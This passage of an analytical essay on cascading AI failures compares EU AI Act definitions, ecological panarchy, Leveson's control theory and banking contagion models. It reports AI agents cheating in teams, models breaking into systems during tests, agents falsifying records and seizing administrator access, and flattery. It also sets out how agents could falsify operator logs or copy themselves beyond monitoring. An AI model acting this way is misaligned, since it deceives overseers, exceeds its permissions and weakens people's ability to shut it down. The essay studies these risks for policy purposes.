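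Their main advice is that governments should be able to act early, on incomplete evidence, because the case for strong measures can weaken as the evidence improves. For example, closing a border works best before a disease has crossed it. If a failure doubles every day, waiting a week for proof multiplies the number of affected deployments by 128. But if the failure was going to die out anyway, acting early does only harm, and indicators that give mostly false alarms would make that mistake common.

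### How far does European law look?

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

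Kolt and colleagues criticise this definition for largely ignoring cascades, but they quote it without the clause about the value chain. The act's introductory text also mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, as Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) show in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Kolt and colleagues' criticism is fairer if it concerns the direction in which failures spread. Hacker and colleagues point out that the value chain runs downwards, from a model to the products built on it. A flaw that reaches ten thousand products this way fits the definition well, but misbehaviour that passes sideways, from one firm's agents to another's, fits less clearly.

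Tying systemic risk to the most advanced models can also leave out a smaller model inside a payment system that could do more damage than a stronger one few people use. A model can lose its systemic-risk status when a better one appears, even though the same hospitals and banks still depend on it. Hacker and colleagues would prefer to define systemic risk broadly and then decide separately, on practical grounds, which companies have duties.

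Those duties extend partly beyond the model. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, includes a duty to evaluate the model and a separate duty to assess and reduce risks that may stem from its use. The voluntary Code of Practice gives the details in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The chapter applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", but under it they should also consider the software around a model where they can reasonably foresee it. The chapter also lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk and requires developers to monitor their models inside the products they run themselves.

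The decision to release a model still depends mainly on the model itself. The Code requires signatories to define risk levels in terms of model capabilities for the four risks they must all assess, such as loss of control and cyberattacks. Cascading is only one of several contributing characteristics that developers consider when they identify risks. They must describe how others build the model into products, but only as far as they know, and they may not be able to see another company's private deployment.

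Another gap appears when a model runs on a very large platform, which has its own duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to Hacker and colleagues, the platform's risk assessment is presumed to satisfy the AI Act's duties for the model too, unless someone identifies a significant risk it does not cover. X's assessments did not cover Grok. Hacker and colleagues therefore propose that each assessment examine how the model and the platform change each other's risks.

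### Would a better test have caught it?

The AI cases in the earlier sections allow a rough check of the claim that testing at one scale misses cascades. The answers below are judgements made in hindsight.

| Case | Would a better test at one scale have caught it? | What that test would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, a test of the model for flattery before release | Little |
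| Cheating in teams of agents | Yes, a test of the team, though not of an agent working alone | How far the cheating would spread in larger networks |
| Claude's break-ins during tests | Yes, a check that the test environment had no route to the internet | Little |
| Different models making the same errors | Yes, but only a test that compares several models | Which services depend on those models |
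| Polish doctors' lower detection rates | Yes, a test of the doctors without AI, not of the AI | Whether the loss matters to the wider health system |
| Traits passed through training data | Partly, if a tester knew which trait to look for | Which other models had learned from the same source |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Partly, since monitoring of the test environment did raise alerts | That training had carried the habit into a new model |
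| Grok's images on X | Partly, since a test would have shown that the model undressed people | How many images X's public replies would produce |
| The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Partly, if a test had found the jailbreak first | That an order about foreigners would cut off everyone |
| The November outages | Perhaps, at each organisation separately | Nothing known, since no cascade between organisations has come to light |

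Better tests at one scale would probably have caught half of these cases, but only GPT-4o's flattery required an ordinary test of one model. The cases involving the teams, the break-ins and the doctors required tests of a deployment, and shared errors required a comparison of models. The evidence is therefore stronger against testing only individual models than against testing one scale at a time.

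A cross-scale view helps most in the four partial cases, where a test could have found the original fault but not how far its effects would reach. For example, a tester could not have predicted millions of images just from knowing that Grok would undress people in photos. But if the tester also knew that Grok posted its answers publicly, to a large audience that could copy the request, they would have had good reason to expect very many.

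Hindsight makes the single-scale tests look better than they were. A developer can easily test for flattery once somebody has thought of it, but there are countless other behaviours to test for. Asking which faults a platform would multiply, or which ones other agents would copy, can help a developer choose which to test. The list of cases also favours sudden failures with a visible cause. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the more serious failures may be quiet ones that weaken people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. It is a perspective piece without new data, but its argument would explain why few such failures appear in the table.

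The November outages show the opposite danger, since people who were looking for a cascade across society thought they saw one.

### Do other theories already cover this?

Sociologists and engineers, like ecologists, study how failures arise from interactions. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are a normal possibility in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave little time to intervene. The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which each level of an organisation, and the regulators above it, must be able to observe the level below, understand what is happening and act on it.

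Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They accept that good test scores are necessary but deny that such scores establish safety, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. In one of their examples, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the new 737 MAX-8 airliner. The system differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed. A firm makes a similar mistake if it assumes that a model will behave well in one deployment because it did in another.

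Leveson's approach explains much of the Hugging Face attack without drawing on ecology. OpenAI's staff could observe the agents but did not understand what the message board meant, so they acted on the wrong part of the system. The approach also allows for slow decline. Kroll and colleagues describe a "drift towards failure", in which organisations neglect maintenance and stop following procedures that seem unnecessary.

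Ordinary epidemiology covers how a fault spreads from agent to agent. Its reproduction number depends on both how likely a model is to copy the fault and how the agents are connected, so it crosses scales without needing an adaptive cycle.

Panarchy's distinctive claim, that success makes systems rigid and fragile, has the weakest evidence of any part of the theory. Panarchy is more useful for studying recovery, because it directs attention to what survives a collapse and shapes what develops afterward. Leveson's method concentrates on preventing accidents or returning a system to normal, and a simple epidemic model stops when the outbreak does. After OpenAI rebuilt its store, the agents still had their trained habit of looking for one another. A control engineer could also include training in the analysis, but would have to think of it unprompted. Researchers can test a related idea, also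 missing from the simplest epidemic models, that a system is safer when units at several scales can do the same job.

Leveson's method also works best when somebody is responsible for each level. Agents from thousands of companies may interact through one public code repository, and no manager oversees them all. Ecology and epidemiology suit that situation better because they do not assume a common controller. For a single company, it is more practical to start with Leveson's questions and a measured reproduction number than to try to identify a phase of panarchy's cycle.

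### What banking borrowed from ecology

Finance has already tried to learn from ecology. In 2011 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May published a paper in *Nature* that compared banking systems with food webs and epidemics. May had shown in 1972 that a large, randomly linked ecosystem tends to be stable only if

σ√(SC) < 1

where S is the number of species, C is the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link relative to each species' tendency to return to normal. Quadrupling the number of species halves the link strength that the system can tolerate. Links that help individual species may therefore still make the whole less stable.

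Haldane and May argued that banks had become too connected and too alike, according to Physics Today's *Biology provides insights into recent banking crisis*. An example shows why inspecting banks one at a time would miss this. In it, two independent portfolios each lose half their value in 9% of years and all of it in 1%, and a bank fails if it loses more than 45% of its assets.

| | One given bank fails | Both banks fail |
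|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds one portfolio | 10% of years | 1% of years |
| Each bank holds half of both | 2.8% of years | 2.8% of years |

Sharing the portfolios makes each bank much safer, so an inspector of either one would approve, but it also almost triples the chance that both fail. Something similar could happen in AI if every firm sensibly chose the most accurate model, since accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

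*Banking as an ecosystem* (Collins, 2011) describes the paper's proposals, which included tougher rules for banks that endanger the whole system, more variety among banks and a more modular structure. Regulators have since adopted part of this programme, and international rules now require the largest and most connected banks to hold extra capital. It is harder to say how much ecology contributed. According to Hacker and colleagues, systemic risk entered financial policy in 1990, and an EU regulation defined it in 2010 as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" with potentially serious economic consequences. The paper came a year later, although Haldane and May had each made similar comparisons before the 2010 regulation. Unlike the AI Act's definition, the 2010 one does not depend on how advanced any one institution is.

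In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson (2011) objected to basing policy on the comparison. Johnson warned that a small change in what counts as a link or an infection can turn a stable model into an unstable one. Links in a market also change as fast as the banks do, which ordinary food-web models do not allow for. Johnson wanted rigorous tests against financial data before anyone proposed rules. The economist Thomas Lux replied in the same issue that bank regulation had ignored interactions altogether, and that the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 had spread like a disease from a super-spreader. But Lux also wanted better data on how banks were connected.

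Johnson's warning applies at least as strongly to AI, because agents can form new links within minutes and developers replace models within months. Lux's reply also applies, because the links could still cause harm if nobody studied them. Both are reasons to measure the real connections between deployments before writing rules about how many there should be.

### Can people simply switch it off?

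One serious objection is that cascades in nature may be a poor guide to cascades in AI. People design and own AI systems and can shut them down, whereas no one designed the forests in which the budworm evolved or can switch them off. Operators can also change AI systems much faster than foresters can change a forest. OpenAI removed much of GPT-4o's flattery in one night, and an operator can quickly cut a link between agents.

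But people also design, own and regulate banks, and can close them, yet the 2008 financial crisis still happened. No one owned the network of loans between the banks. AI has the same problem wherever agents from different companies share a platform. Each company can stop its own agents, but it may not know that another company's agents have copied a fault from them.

Shutting a system down also becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch, but an operator whose system had been in use for a year might hesitate long enough for a failure to spread.

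Unlike trees, AI agents can also interfere with the people and systems that control them. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that takes its title from Leveson's book, lists ways this could happen at every level of control. An agent could falsify the logs that its operator reads or copy itself to a computer that the operator does not monitor, and AI could help its owner lobby a regulator. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI's agents falsified entries in some of their own records and gained administrator access to the store they were using. An off switch still works in such cases if the agents cannot reach it and the person who controls it has a source of information that the agents cannot alter.
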